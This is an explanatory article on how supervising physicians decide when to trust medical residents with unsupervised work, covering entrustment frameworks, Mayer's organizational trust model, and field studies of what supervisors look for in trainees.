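# What drives supervising physicians' decisions to trust trainees with unsupervised work

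## How doctors in training earn unsupervised work

A medical degree does not make doctors ready to practice alone, so in most countries they first spend several years in a teaching hospital, treating patients while they learn a specialty such as surgery, anesthesia or pediatrics. In the United States, these doctors are called residents, and their stage of training is abbreviated as PGY, for postgraduate year. A PGY1 is in the first year after medical school. The fully qualified physicians who supervise residents and are responsible for the patients' care are called attendings. Residents do much of the hospital's daily work. They admit patients, order drugs, put in lines and drains, and cover the wards at night, when the attending may be at home. Many times a day, an attending has to decide whether a particular resident can do a particular task alone, which researchers call an entrustment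 decision. Researchers have been trying to find out whether these decisions depend on the resident's skill, the resident's honesty and care, how sick the patient is, or who is on duty.

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits American residency programs, sets the formal rules for supervising residents. Under its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), the attending physician is "ultimately responsible" for the patient, though every physician involved shares responsibility. Supervising faculty must also delegate portions of care to residents, based on the patient's needs and each resident's skills.

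Giving trainees too little or too much independence does harm. Wiese, Kilty and Bennett (2018), in *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, reviewed 90 studies of how residents and senior doctors work together. Residents whose supervisors micromanaged them and handed over very little grew frustrated, lost motivation and came out poorly prepared for independent practice. Those left almost entirely alone took on unsafe work, felt overwhelmed and feared that nobody would notice their limits. Because 67 of the studies were qualitative, the evidence is mostly about what people experienced and described, and much less about how many patients were harmed.

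Too much freedom endangers a resident's current patients, while too little endangers those the resident will treat years later with no attending to call. ACGME lists the safety of both groups among its principles, but the attending on duty is accountable only for current patients. Public scandal adds to the pressure for closer supervision. The preventable death of a college student after her admission to an American hospital in 1984 helped to shake confidence in medical care, and supervision has tightened in the decades since. Some medical educators now worry that residents hardly experience full responsibility before they finish training.

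### A forecast rather than a grade

An entrustment decision is a judgment about what a trainee will do next time, without the supervisor present, whereas a grade is a judgment of how well the trainee has already done. Schumacher (2024), in *Entrustable professional activities*, likewise describes the decision as forward-looking, not as a report of past performance or of the supervision the trainee received. Rating forms for entrustment are therefore worded differently from conventional forms, on which supervisors give a mark between poor and excellent. In *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation*, a 2024 study from occupational therapy, clinical teachers instead had to imagine supervising the trainee again in a similar task and situation, and to choose how they would assign the work.

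Olle ten Cate, an education researcher in Utrecht who introduced much of the field's vocabulary, argues in *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016) that entrustment recognizes a trainee's ability and adds a right and a duty to do the work. A grade doesn't change what the trainee may or must do. Of ten Cate's four conditions for trusting a trainee (ability, integrity, reliability and humility), only ability resembles what an examination measures.

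Humility matters for a practical reason. Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* that a clinical supervisor can usually still step in, which is not true of every relationship of trust. But a supervisor who has left the room can step in only if the resident calls. The supervisor therefore also has to judge the resident's discernment, meaning the ability to recognize the limits of one's own knowledge and skill and to ask for help in time. A resident with excellent technical skills who never calls may be a greater risk than an average one who does.

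*Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* (2020) compared clinicians' ratings of medical students' skill with how far they would trust those students with the next patient. The two ratings agreed closely at the top of the scale. When clinicians would have let a student work unsupervised, they also rated the student's skill at or near the advanced level in 83 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the task. The match was looser in the middle. Among students whom clinicians would have trusted to write up a patient only if someone double-checked all the findings, 55.5 percent were rated competent or nearly so at documentation, and another 41.4 percent advanced or nearly so. Some of this mismatch may be noise, since both scales are rough, and we can't tell from the figures what else the clinicians considered.

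### Five levels of supervision

*Entrustable professional activities versus competencies and skills* (ten Cate and Schumacher, 2022) defines an entrustable professional activity, or EPA, as a unit of clinical work that a program can hand to a trainee who has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. An EPA has a beginning, an end and a recognizable result, and is distinct from the qualities of the person doing it. The idea dates from 2005. It responded to a complaint that the lists of competencies then in fashion did not translate directly into the everyday activities of practice, according to *Entrustable professional activities and entrustment decision-making for competency-based education* (ten Cate and Hennus, 2024). An attending can entrust a trainee with a lumbar puncture in a child or the chairing of a family meeting, two of ten Cate's examples, but not with a competency such as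 "communication."

Placing a central line would also qualify. A central line is a thin tube that a doctor threads into a large vein in the neck, chest or groin, for instance to give drugs too harsh for a small vein. The procedure is routine in intensive care, but the needle can hit an artery or puncture a lung. A resident's permission to do it grows through five levels:

1. **Observe.** The resident stands at the bedside and watches the attending find the vein with ultrasound, pass the needle and secure the tube.
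2. **Act under direct supervision.** The resident places the line while the attending stays in the room, ready to take over at any moment. Early on they may share the job.
3. **Act under indirect supervision.** The attending is elsewhere, minutes away or on the phone. Afterwards the attending may check everything about the line, later perhaps only the X-ray that shows where the tip lies, and eventually nothing.
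4. **Act without supervision.** No supervisor is available at short notice. The resident places the line and reports it the same day or the next, and the department keeps general oversight of the work.
5. **Supervise others.** The resident, by now a senior one, stands beside a PGY1 and decides when to take the needle back.

The move from direct to indirect supervision is the biggest change, because the attending is no longer in the room to see a needle going the wrong way and stop it. From down the corridor, the attending learns of trouble from the resident or an X-ray, sometimes too late to step in.

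For many residents, the supervisor is another resident. Ma, Teteris and colleagues (2011), in *Who is teaching and supervising our junior residents' central venous catheterizations?*, surveyed first-year internal medicine residents at two Canadian institutions before a simulator course. Of the 32 who took part, half had received no training in central lines, and 63 percent of the others had learned only from senior residents. The survey is old and small, and fewer than half of the eligible residents took part, but it suggests that supervisors are not always experienced attendings.

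ACGME uses a coarser scale. Under direct supervision, the attending is physically present or, where the specialty allows it, watches live over video. PGY1s must start with the attending physically present. Under indirect supervision, the attending is not watching but is immediately available. Under oversight, the attending reviews the work afterward, which is close to the fourth level above. Such rules can cap a trainee's level regardless of skill. *Bridging the gap*, a 2016 study of an emergency department that had to supervise its PGY1 doctors at all times, concluded that unsupervised practice might not be a practical goal for the first year.

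American residency programs may soon have to be more explicit about how they judge a resident's readiness to work with conditional independence. In September 2026, ACGME posted a proposed revision to its rules, intended to take effect in July 2028, that would require each program to cover this in a written supervision policy. One option in the accompanying guidance is to require a fixed number of successful supervised procedures before indirect supervision. Programs could easily keep such a count for central lines, but it would be of little use in predicting whether a resident will call for help when the wire does not pass.

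### Kinds of trust and kinds of decision

In 2016, an international group of medical educators led by ten Cate published the most widely used classification of trust, which distinguishes three kinds by their basis. Presumptive trust is based on credentials alone, as when an attending has never met a new second-year resident but knows that the resident has a degree, passed the first year and was recommended by a colleague. Initial trust is based on first impressions, perhaps from one morning round together. The group warned that initial trust is open to halo effects, in which an early impression affects how the supervisor sees everything later. Grounded trust is based on prolonged experience with the trainee, with enough observation to justify unsupervised work.

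In the studies Wiese and colleagues reviewed, supervisors also began with a trainee's stage of training and other people's reports, then looked for evidence of their own. In procedural specialties, they also considered how many procedures the trainee had done and how comfortable the trainee felt. Short rotations make this harder, because an attending who works with a trainee for only a week or two may never get past first impressions. The ACGME requires supervision assignments to be long enough for faculty to assess each resident's knowledge and skills, but it does not specify a number of weeks.

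The group also distinguishes decisions by what they settle. An ad hoc entrustment decision is a one-off judgment at the bedside. The supervisor weighs how trustworthy the trainee seems, how risky the situation is, how urgent the task is and whether it suits this learner now. Holzhausen and colleagues (2017), in *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*, give the example of a senior medical student about to take the history of a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor may be content to hear the student's account afterwards. If the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain, the same supervisor might want to be in the room, even though the student is just as able. Ad hoc decisions set no precedent, and Jonker, Klasen and colleagues (2024), in *Entrustment with health care tasks*, observe that supervisors sometimes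 make them without putting them into words.

In a summative entrustment decision, a program director or committee reviews evidence from many occasions and grants a resident lasting permission to do something without supervision, such as placing central lines. The decision should rest on grounded trust. It should also hold across shifts and supervisors, so the group wanted it to depend as much as possible on the trainee and hardly at all on who was supervising or how busy the ward was.

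### Five groups of factors

The 2016 group considered a much wider range of possible influences on ad hoc decisions and sorted them into five categories. The table lists some of these factors, using the example of placing a central line in the middle of the night.

| Group | Factors | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee | Competence, conscientiousness, truthfulness, recognition of limits, self-confidence | The resident has placed a dozen lines and once stopped to call for help |
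| Supervisor | Clinical experience, experience of supervising, general readiness to rely on others (trust propensity), past adverse events involving trainees | The attending once had a resident puncture a lung |
| Situation | Staffing, time of day, competing tasks, legal and organizational rules | It is 3 a.m. and a second patient is deteriorating |
| Task | Complexity, risk to the patient, urgency, how often the task comes up | The patient bleeds easily and needs the drug within the hour |
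| Relationship | Length and intensity of contact, shared expectations, the supervisor's mixed role as coach and evaluator | They have worked together for three days |

The group called competence, conscientiousness, truthfulness and discernment fundamental to any entrustment decision. This puts heavy weight on character, since only competence is a skill in the ordinary sense. The group was describing what should count, and supervisors at 3 a.m. may decide on other grounds.

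Thirteen authors drew up the scheme from discussions at a two-day expert meeting in September 2013 and a later review of the literature. It classifies influences that experts and earlier studies had named, but does not measure how much each one matters. The table therefore doesn't show whether an attending would choose an honest resident of average skill over a brilliant but less truthful one to place a central line unsupervised, or whether a nervous attending would trust neither. The groups also overlap in practice, since the same patient may seem complex to a new attending and simple to an experienced one.

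To learn how supervisors weigh different factors, researchers have borrowed theories of trust from the study of organizations, followed teams on the wards, and interviewed supervisors about cases they remembered. They have also asked supervisors to rank the qualities of a trainee, surveyed them on why their judgments differ, and run experiments that change one cue and hold the rest constant. To study decisions that affected real patients and careers, they have examined operating-room records and committee deliberations.

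## Theories of trust applied to clinical supervision

Much of the theory behind entrustment comes from a management paper on trust between people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) tried to explain why one particular person (the trustor) trusts another (the trustee). In a teaching hospital, these are usually the attending and the resident. Medical educators have relied on the model for years, but they have had to adapt it because it includes only two people and leaves out the patient.

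### The 1995 model

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions. The trustor expects the trustee to do something that matters to the trustor, and is willing to depend on it whether or not the trustor can watch or control the trustee. Trust differs from predictability. Employees can predict that a boss will punish whoever brings bad news, but they will not risk bringing him any. Trust also differs from cooperation, since two colleagues who distrust each other may still work together smoothly if their manager would punish any betrayal.

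The trustor judges the trustee on three qualities. Ability means the skills that let someone get results in a particular domain, so a company may trust a gifted analyst with its figures but not with its most important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the trustor for reasons other than selfish gain, as a mentor wants to help a protégé. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Trust depends on how the trustor perceives these qualities, and that perception may be wrong. A serious lack of any one quality can undermine trust, but Mayer and colleagues did not specify how low each could fall before trust was lost.

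Some people also trust more readily than others. Mayer and colleagues treated this general willingness to trust, called trust propensity, as a stable trait that varies with personality, experience and culture. It determines how much people trust someone they know nothing about, and it still matters once they know more. For example, a manager might treat one employee generously but deal dishonestly with everyone else. If that employee is trusting by nature, the generosity may be enough to earn their trust, while a warier person would expect to be betrayed eventually.

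So far the trustor has risked nothing, since trust is only a willingness. Before acting on it, the trustor compares it with the perceived risk, meaning the possible gains and losses and their likelihood, leaving aside anything to do with this particular trustee. With *T* for trust and *R* for perceived risk, the argument is:

*T* = *f*(ability, benevolence, integrity, propensity), and the trustor takes the risk if *T* > *R*.

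Mayer and colleagues specified neither the function *f* nor a common unit for trust (*T*) and risk (*R*), so nobody can calculate what a given attending will do. The inequality does imply that an attending may trust a resident as much as before and still refuse to let them work unsupervised because the current patient is sicker.

The outcome then influences the next decision. If an employee handles an important task well, the manager thinks better of the employee's ability, benevolence or integrity, whichever seems to explain the result. A bad outcome has the opposite effect.

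### What medical educators changed

Cianciolo and Kegg (2013), in *Behavioral Specification of the Entrustment Process*, divided entrustment into two steps that an outsider could assess: judging whether the trainee is ready and choosing how to limit the risk. In their example, an emergency physician is responsible for a 65-year-old man with abdominal pain and has never worked with the resident, a second-year orthopedic trainee. Colleagues tell him that she seems professional but may struggle with patients who arrive without a diagnosis. He has regretted trusting residents from other specialties before, so he checks on the patient much sooner and more thoroughly than he otherwise would. She improves during the rotation, but he keeps supervising her closely, and she stops trying to learn more than she needs to finish it.

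Under Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model, the resident's good work should have raised her attending's trust. But an attending who never lets a resident make a decision alone has few outcomes to learn from. Mayer and colleagues described a related problem with strong control systems, where a supervisor may attribute good behavior to the controls and learn little about the person.

In the 1995 model, propensity to trust is a normal ingredient of trust. Cianciolo and Kegg wanted training to weaken its influence, so that supervisors' decisions would depend more on what they had seen the trainee do. Their model is therefore partly a recommendation. Kegg had noticed that some emergency physicians took over completely, some delegated only the simple decisions, and others asked questions that drew attention to what the resident had missed. The same physician might do any of these, depending on the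 resident and the situation.

Holzhausen and colleagues kept the three qualities but separated the intention to entrust from the supervision the trainee actually receives. They added the supervisor's past experience and relationship with the trainee as influences on the intention. Perceived risk, which depends on the task and the setting, comes between the intention and the supervision. The attending can also supervise more or less closely, rather than only take or refuse the risk.

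This separation matters for research because an attending's behavior doesn't reliably show how much they trust a trainee. *An Innovative Undergraduate Medical Curriculum Using Entrustable Professional Activities* repeats the view that trust is necessary but not sufficient for entrustment. But as Holzhausen and colleagues point out, an attending may give an urgent task to an inexperienced trainee because no one else is around, which suggests that trust isn't always necessary. They propose comparing decisions within settings that work in similar ways, an approach they took from research on military command teams. An intensive care unit at night and a primary care clinic during office hours would probably count as different settings.

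Damodaran, Shulruf and Jones (2017), in *Trust and risk*, revised the list of qualities to competence, willingness, integrity and capacity. Capacity covers time and resources, which an able and honest person may still lack. They also described trust and control as two ways of dealing with risk. They gave the example of how simple procedures were taught before simulators, when nurses often went through formal training and sign-off while doctors learned by "see one, do one, teach one." Ten Cate, Hart and colleagues (2016), in *Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training*, wrote that control tries to exclude risk, while trust partly accepts it.

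The unified model of Gin and colleagues includes the patient and describes trust in every direction between patient, trainee and supervisor. The trainee has to decide whether to accept the supervisor's trust, and accepting it is a risk because help may not come when it is needed. The patient has to trust both doctors. Gin and colleagues also argue that trust requires more than a willingness to take risks, since a gambler has that too. A gambler can also assess someone's ability and integrity but, in their view, doesn't need to believe in that person's benevolence.

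### A night call

In the earlier example of the 3 a.m. central line, the patient bleeds easily, a drug is due within the hour and a second patient is deteriorating. The attending could be at home, 25 minutes from the hospital, when the resident phones.

The attending starts with her general readiness to trust people and what she has learned in three days of working with the resident. She asks how many of the dozen lines he has placed were in patients who bleed easily, because ability in one kind of case may not carry over to another. He has placed one, with a senior doctor standing by. He told her on the first day about a blood result he had forgotten to check, which is some evidence of integrity. His call suggests that he knows his limits, though it would be weaker evidence if the hospital required a call before every line. She also remembers another resident who once punctured a lung. The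 1995 model has no obvious place for that memory unless it has made her warier of people in general. Holzhausen and colleagues would list it separately, as experience.

She concludes that she would let him place an ordinary line alone. This is the intention to entrust. Then she considers the risk, which is high tonight because of the bleeding, the deadline and the other patient. The resident may have the skill but lack what Damodaran and colleagues call capacity. She decides to drive in. She might have stayed home, with the same opinion of the resident, if an intensive care doctor in the building had been free to stand beside him.

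Suppose the supervisor arrives and lets the trainee begin placing the line, and his needle hits the artery. He stops, presses on the spot and immediately tells her what happened. She probably now thinks slightly less of his ability but more of his integrity, so she may supervise his next line more closely but worry less about what he will do when she is not there. If she had placed the line herself, she would have learned almost nothing about his ability or integrity.

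### Risk and benevolence when there is a patient

In the 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues, the trustor is the one at risk. For example, a supervisor who hands over an important account will face the consequences if the employee mishandles it. When a trainee handles a night call, however, it is the patient who may be physically harmed. Damodaran and colleagues argue that the attending is vulnerable too, because she is responsible for the patient and a mistake could damage her reputation or bring legal trouble. *Trust and risk pitfalls in medical education* (Damodaran, Jones and Shulruf, 2021), which reports interviews with clinical teachers, also highlights the personal consequences of misplaced trust.

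The risk to the attending and the risk to the patient can differ. An attending who fears a lawsuit may drive to the hospital when the patient would have been just as safe without her, while a tired one may stay in bed even though this puts the patient at greater risk. Both have compared their trust in the trainee with the risk they perceive, and the 1995 model gives no reason to prefer one risk to the other.

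In an example from Damodaran and colleagues, a supervisor gives a weak junior doctor a bare pass, which moves him on to the next rotation. This lowers the risk to patients on the supervisor's own ward but exposes patients on the next ward to it. Something similar may happen at the end of training. Gin and colleagues report an informal poll of 329 people at workshops and conferences in 2022 and 2023, many of whom remembered signing off a trainee without full confidence that the trainee had met critical objectives. Patients who later see such a doctor don't have the supervisor's information and have little choice, so Gin and colleagues hold training institutions responsible for ensuring that those patients' trust is justified. Their model lists the risks and benefits separately for patient, supervisor and trainee, but it has no rule for weighing one person's risk against another's.

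Benevolence fits even less well. Mayer and colleagues defined it as goodwill toward the trustor, but out of goodwill toward the attending, a resident might hesitate to wake her at 3 a.m., and that could kill the patient. Damodaran and colleagues replaced the word with "willingness," partly because benevolence already has a meaning in medical ethics, but they still described something close to goodwill toward the supervisor. Gin and colleagues directed it toward the patient and divided it among several qualities in a longer list of what makes a trainee trustworthy. Their version suits supervision better, because the attending needs the resident to put the patient's safety ahead of the attending's sleep.

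Redefining benevolence as care for the patient, however, weakens one of the model's predictions. Mayer and colleagues predicted that integrity would matter most early in a relationship, because the trustor can learn about it from other people, and that benevolence toward the trustor would matter later, because it takes time to show. But an attending can see how a resident treats patients on the first morning, or ask the nurses, so there is much less reason to expect benevolence toward patients to matter only later.

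The definition of trust must also be broadened to cover clinical supervision, because attendings can monitor residents and usually do. Mayer and colleagues counted monitoring as a sign that the trustor is not taking a risk. By that standard, an attending who lets a resident work alone and then rechecks every finding is relying mostly on control.

### Predictions and evidence

Mayer and colleagues listed six propositions for others to test. Applied to residents, they come out roughly as follows.

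| Proposition in the 1995 model | What it would mean on the ward |
|---|---|
| Propensity raises trust before the trustor has information | A trusting attending gives an unknown resident more freedom on the first day |
| Trust depends on ability, benevolence, integrity and propensity | A skilled resident who seems dishonest gets less trust than an equally skilled honest one |
| Integrity has its clearest effect early | A reputation for honesty counts most in the first days |
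| Benevolence gains influence over time | Signs of goodwill count for more after several months |
| Risk-taking depends on trust and perceived risk | The same resident gets closer supervision with a sicker patient |
| Outcomes change the trustor's perceptions | A well-handled night brings more freedom the next week |

The link between ability and trust has the most direct support. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* drew on 4,217 evaluations of 353 medical students. Across all their clinical placements, students' average skill ratings correlated with their average entrustment ratings at 0.70 to 0.77. Within single placements, the correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.75 and were lowest in obstetrics and gynecology. However, clinicians gave both ratings on the same form, so a good overall impression of a student could have raised both.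 The analysis also left out integrity and humility, so it can't show whether ability matters more than they do.

The most suggestive evidence on propensity comes from medical students, not supervisors. In *Smiling and first impressions in ad hoc entrustment decisions*, Bauermann, Schindler and colleagues (2026) asked 268 medical students whether they would hand a clinical task to a fellow student, whom they saw only as an animated face in a five-second video. Each participant made 72 such decisions, and the number of yes answers ranged from 0 to 72, with a median of 40. The published variances imply that differences between participants explain about a third of the variation in answers, and differences between faces almost none. Propensity should produce this pattern when people have almost nothing else to go on. But Bauermann and colleagues did not measure propensity separately, and a participant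 who gave the same answer 72 times may have been rushing. *Big five personality traits of medical students and workplace performance* (2024) left the effect of supervisors' own personalities to future research.

Much of the other support for the 1995 model comes from interviews. Damodaran and colleagues argued that the model predicts what qualitative researchers have found, because the factors supervisors mention concern the trainee, the supervisor, the task and its context, or the relationship. But almost anything an attending could say about a resident would fit one of these categories, so the interviews could hardly have contradicted the model and are weak support for it. In focus groups of emergency physicians, for instance, *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* identified the faculty's disposition toward entrustment as a theme. This resembles the model's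 propensity to trust, but a theme doesn't show how much disposition changes a decision. Holzhausen and colleagues add that people explaining past decisions tend to mention what is easy to put into words, and may miss influences such as their own mood.

The three qualities may also be hard to tell apart in practice. Gin and colleagues note that when researchers measure patients' trust in doctors, the supposedly separate parts behave like a single overall rating. If the same is true of attendings' ratings of residents, researchers will not be able to tell from a questionnaire whether integrity has its own effect.

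Testing the propositions about time and feedback would require following the same attendings and residents over weeks or months, and none of the medical models described here came with such a study. Holzhausen and colleagues acknowledged that the sizes of the effects were unknown and that their propositions still needed testing. Seven years later, in *'Trust' in health professions education*, Damodaran (2024) was still asking for durable, testable formulations of trust, in a field where one review had counted more than 300 theories and models.

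Cianciolo and Kegg had already proposed a training exercise that comes close to a test. A supervisor would read about a resident and judge the resident's readiness, then watch a short video of the resident at work, judge again and choose a level of oversight. The change between the two judgments would show how much the supervisor relied on direct observation. Researchers could also keep the resident the same but make the patient in the case sicker, to see whether oversight changed while the judgment of the resident did not. But Mayer and colleagues insisted that a full test must measure actual risk-taking as well as willingness, and an attending who chooses to stay home in a computer exercise may still go to the hospital when a real patient is involved.

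## Field observation of what supervisors look for

Researchers who follow hospital teams can see what attendings do with real patients, which a computer exercise can't show. The best-known example is a Canadian study, *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (2008). Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues observed hospital teams for 216 hours and interviewed their members to learn how supervisors judge whether a trainee is ready to work independently. They found that supervisors consider four dimensions of trustworthiness: knowledge and skill, discernment of limitations, truthfulness, and conscientiousness. In 2016, the group led by ten Cate called the same four qualities fundamental to any entrustment decision.

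### How the study worked

Kennedy and colleagues recruited 12 teams from internal medicine wards and emergency departments in the teaching hospitals of one Canadian city. The 88 team members were 44 residents, 24 medical students, 12 attendings and 8 nurses. In the emergency department every trainee reported directly to the attending, while on the wards senior trainees also supervised junior ones. An observer joined each team for six three-hour periods over a month, at rounds, in teaching sessions and on night shifts, and wrote down what supervisors and trainees said to each other and who was listening. The teams had agreed to let a researcher watch all their clinical work but did not know that supervision was the subject. This should have kept attendings from supervising more carefully for the observer's benefit, though an observer's presence may still change how people act.

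Toward the end of each team's month, the researchers interviewed its members for about 15 minutes each about supervising trainees or working under supervision. They completed 65 of these interviews but missed 23 emergency trainees who had already moved to other rotations. They then held 36 longer interviews in which participants reacted to video vignettes, short filmed scenes meant to reveal influences that people act on but don't usually mention. Participants still had to explain their reactions in words, so the method only partly avoids the problem that Holzhausen and colleagues raised about interviews.

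The study used grounded theory, in which researchers start without a hypothesis, analyze their notes while still collecting data, and build an explanation from the patterns. The four dimensions are therefore Kennedy and colleagues' summary of what they saw and heard, not qualities that attendings picked from a list. The same fieldwork led to a 2007 paper on how supervisors check trainees' work.

### One blood test, four kinds of failure

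An invented case shows how a trainee can be strong on some of the four dimensions and weak on others. A 72-year-old woman is in the hospital with heart failure, and a resident looks after her under an attending who sees her once a day. She is taking a strong diuretic, a drug that rids the body of excess fluid but also of potassium. If her potassium falls too low, her heart may go into a dangerous rhythm. This morning's blood test shows that her potassium is already low.

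Suppose the resident reads the result but doesn't realize it is dangerous. This is a failure of knowledge. When he gives the attending the number on rounds, she sees the problem and orders potassium, and he learns something. His ignorance does little harm because he reports the number accurately. It could do a great deal of harm at night, when he might not think the result worth a phone call.

In *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, ten Cate and Chen (2020) reviewed 13 publications from ten studies. Task-specific ability was the primary condition for trust in these publications, and it accounted for more of the qualities on the studies' lists than anything else. Nobody in this literature suggests that good character makes up for a lack of skill. Kennedy and colleagues described ability as knowledge and skill, and later researchers broadened it to include anticipating complications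 and adapting when a familiar task takes an unexpected turn.

Suppose the resident knows that low potassium matters and starts to replace it, but the patient's heart tracing has changed in a way he has never seen. If he decides to manage this alone, he fails in discernment. More training would not prevent all such failures, because even better doctors eventually reach their limits. A skilled resident may also be further from help, since attendings leave skilled residents alone with sicker patients. One clinician in the Canadian study said he trusted a trainee because the trainee asked for help when he didn't know something. Ten Cate and Chen add that trainees may recognize that a case is beyond their ability and still not call, because they are ashamed or don't want to be a burden.

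In the third version, the resident never looked up the potassium result. When the attending asks about it on rounds, he says it was normal, so she raises the dose of the diuretic, which lowers the potassium further. Her expertise can't protect the patient, because she has made a sensible decision from a false number. If anything, the resident's skill makes the lie harder to catch, since a knowledgeable resident can invent a result that fits the rest of the case. Such lies may not be rare. In a 1998 survey of internal medicine residents at four teaching hospitals, 14 percent said they were likely to make up a laboratory value in one of the scenarios.

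In the last failure, the resident honestly reports the low result, orders potassium and promises to repeat the test at six in the evening. By six he is busy with a new admission, and he goes home without having done it. He knew what to do and meant to do it, but he wasn't conscientious enough to follow through. In the studies that ten Cate and Chen reviewed, supervisors wanted trainees who did what they had said they would do, followed tasks through and paid attention to detail. Eight of the ten studies described some form of this reliability as important.

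Supervisors would probably call a trainee who is both conscientious and truthful "reliable," which makes the two qualities easy to confuse. An ethics case by Bonder (2007) describes a student who is very conscientious but not always truthful. Leah, a third-year medical student, checks on her patients every morning and reports their overnight events, vital signs and test results so well that the interns (first-year residents) leave her patients until last, and sometimes rely on her reports without having seen the patients first. Then she fudges an answer on rounds. Her diligence makes the fudged answer more dangerous, because the interns who might have caught it have come to rely on her. A trainee can also be forgetful but truthful. If a resident admits at seven that he missed the six o'clock test, the attending still has time to order it.

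### Judging the work by how the trainee describes it

Kennedy and colleagues found that supervisors relied on language cues, judging trainees' trustworthiness partly from how the trainees talked about their patients. Much of this talk happens in case presentations, short spoken reports in which the trainee tells the supervisor who the patient is, what the history, examination and tests have shown, and what should happen next. According to research cited by Cianciolo and Kegg in *Behavioral Specification of the Entrustment Process*, supervisors rarely base their feedback on watching the trainee perform. Instead, they use presentations, colleagues' opinions, the trainee's self-assessment and the trainee's year of training.

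For *Questioning Competence* (2007), Kennedy and Lingard recorded 26 case presentations in emergency medicine and sorted the attendings' questions into three types. Clarifying questions help the attending understand the case ("Was that potassium from this morning?"). Probing questions explore what the trainee understands ("Why would it be low?"), and challenging questions dispute something the trainee has taken for granted ("What makes you sure this is heart failure?"). Kennedy and Lingard identified challenging questions, and probing questions about the case at hand, as the ones attendings used to assess competence. But in the invented case, the clarifying question would matter most, because it would force a resident who has not seen the result to admit it or lie, which a question written to test knowledge would not do.

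Ten Cate and Chen report that supervisors in the Canadian study had more trust in trainees who were forthcoming about omissions or errors than in those who admitted them only when asked. "I haven't seen today's potassium yet" contains the same information whether or not the attending has to ask for it, but a resident who volunteers it also gives her some reason to expect that he will speak up on a night when she doesn't think to ask. By contrast, inaccurate wording and details that didn't fit together made attendings in the fieldwork look more closely at the patient.

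Structure is a more ambiguous sign. Presenting a case in the usual order makes gaps easy to spot, because an attending who expects the test results after the examination will notice if the trainee skips to the plan. It also suggests that the trainee has worked out which facts matter. But medical students practice this order from their first months on the wards, and someone who has mastered it can give a smooth presentation without having examined the patient.

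Hedging can mislead in both directions. A resident who says "I think the potassium was normal" might not have looked, or might have looked last night and be speaking carefully. The attending learns far more if the resident says "it was 3.6 yesterday and today's isn't back yet," which is also a hedge but makes clear exactly what the resident doesn't know. If she treats all hesitation as a sign of weakness, she will think less of the careful resident and more of the one who confidently makes up a number.

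Trainees know that supervisors are listening for such things. In a later paper from the same Canadian team, *Preserving professional credibility*, Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009) found that trainees felt frequent requests for help would threaten their credibility, and that they used rhetorical strategies to protect it. A resident might, for example, phone with a finished plan and ask the attending to confirm it, when he has no idea whether it is right. The trainees' fear seems to conflict with the view of the clinician who trusted a trainee for asking. Both may be correct, since a resident who calls about everything seems to lack skill and one who never calls may lack discernment. An attending therefore learns very little from silence, which could mean that the resident is coping, hasn't noticed the trouble, or is protecting his reputation.

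The case presentation has the same double purpose. It is supposed to pass on information about a patient, but it also tests the person giving it, as the title of Melvin, Rassos and colleagues' *Overshadowed by assessment* (2019) suggests. Their study drew on interviews with 18 trainees and 8 supervisors in Toronto. Research on how supervisors use these presentations to decide on trainees' independence has been slow. Eleven years after Kennedy and colleagues' paper, *Entrustment Checkpoint* (2019) still described the question as unanswered and sought to answer it by interviewing emergency physicians.

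### Why supervisors rely on character

The attending judges the resident mostly on information he gives her. She could watch him work in an operating room, but on a ward he examines the patient without her and then tells her what he found. She has to use that report to assess both the patient and the resident. Its reliability depends on whether he actually looked (conscientiousness), whether he reports what he saw (truthfulness), and whether he mentions what he was unsure of (discernment). If he lacks any of these qualities, her estimate of his skill is unreliable too.

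A few spot checks would do little to protect an attending from a resident who invents facts. Suppose he reports 40 facts on morning rounds, three of them invented, and she picks four at random to verify. Her chance of catching at least one invention is about 28 percent. If she does catch one, she still has 36 unchecked facts and no way of knowing which to believe. If he had instead misread a heart tracing, she would have learned mainly that he is weak at reading heart tracings. An attending therefore has good reason to react more strongly to one lie than to one mistake, even if the mistake did more harm to the patient.

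In practice, attendings don't check residents' work at random, and they also hear about residents from colleagues. Some facts are much easier to verify than others. An attending can look up a potassium result in seconds, so a resident who lies about it risks being caught. She can't look up whether he listened to the patient's lungs or asked about chest pain. She could repeat the examination, but a normal finding wouldn't show that he had done one. She therefore depends on his character most for the history and the physical examination.

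Kennedy and colleagues studied internal and emergency medicine, where much of the work is talking, examining and deciding. A surgeon operating with a resident sees the resident's skill directly and may have less need to infer it from language. But when the resident phones after the operation about a patient's fever, the surgeon has to rely on what the resident says, as an attending on a ward does.

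### Weights and accuracy

The list of four dimensions doesn't show how supervisors weigh them against each other. Kennedy and colleagues would have arrived at the same list if attendings gave all four equal weight, or if skill settled nine decisions out of ten and the other three mattered only with unusual trainees. Supervisors might also treat character as a precondition. *Transactional Competence, Reliability, and Trustworthiness*, a 2025 article, describes faculty as quickly assessing whether a resident is truthful, admits ignorance and calls for help, and only then considering how far to trust the resident with more sophisticated care. On that account, no amount of skill could make up for dishonesty. The description is plausible, but the Canadian observations fit it no better than they fit the alternatives, so researchers have had to use rankings to estimate the weights.

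The fieldwork also can't establish whether the language cues are accurate. The researchers would have needed an independent measure of each trainee, such as a comparison of what trainees reported with what they had done, to see whether the ones attendings trusted had earned it. Without one, a fluent and dishonest trainee could have fooled the observer as easily as the attending. Supervisors can also describe only the dishonesty they have discovered, so their idea of how a lying trainee sounds comes from trainees who lied badly enough to be caught. Testing the cues requires an experiment in which the researcher already knows the truth.

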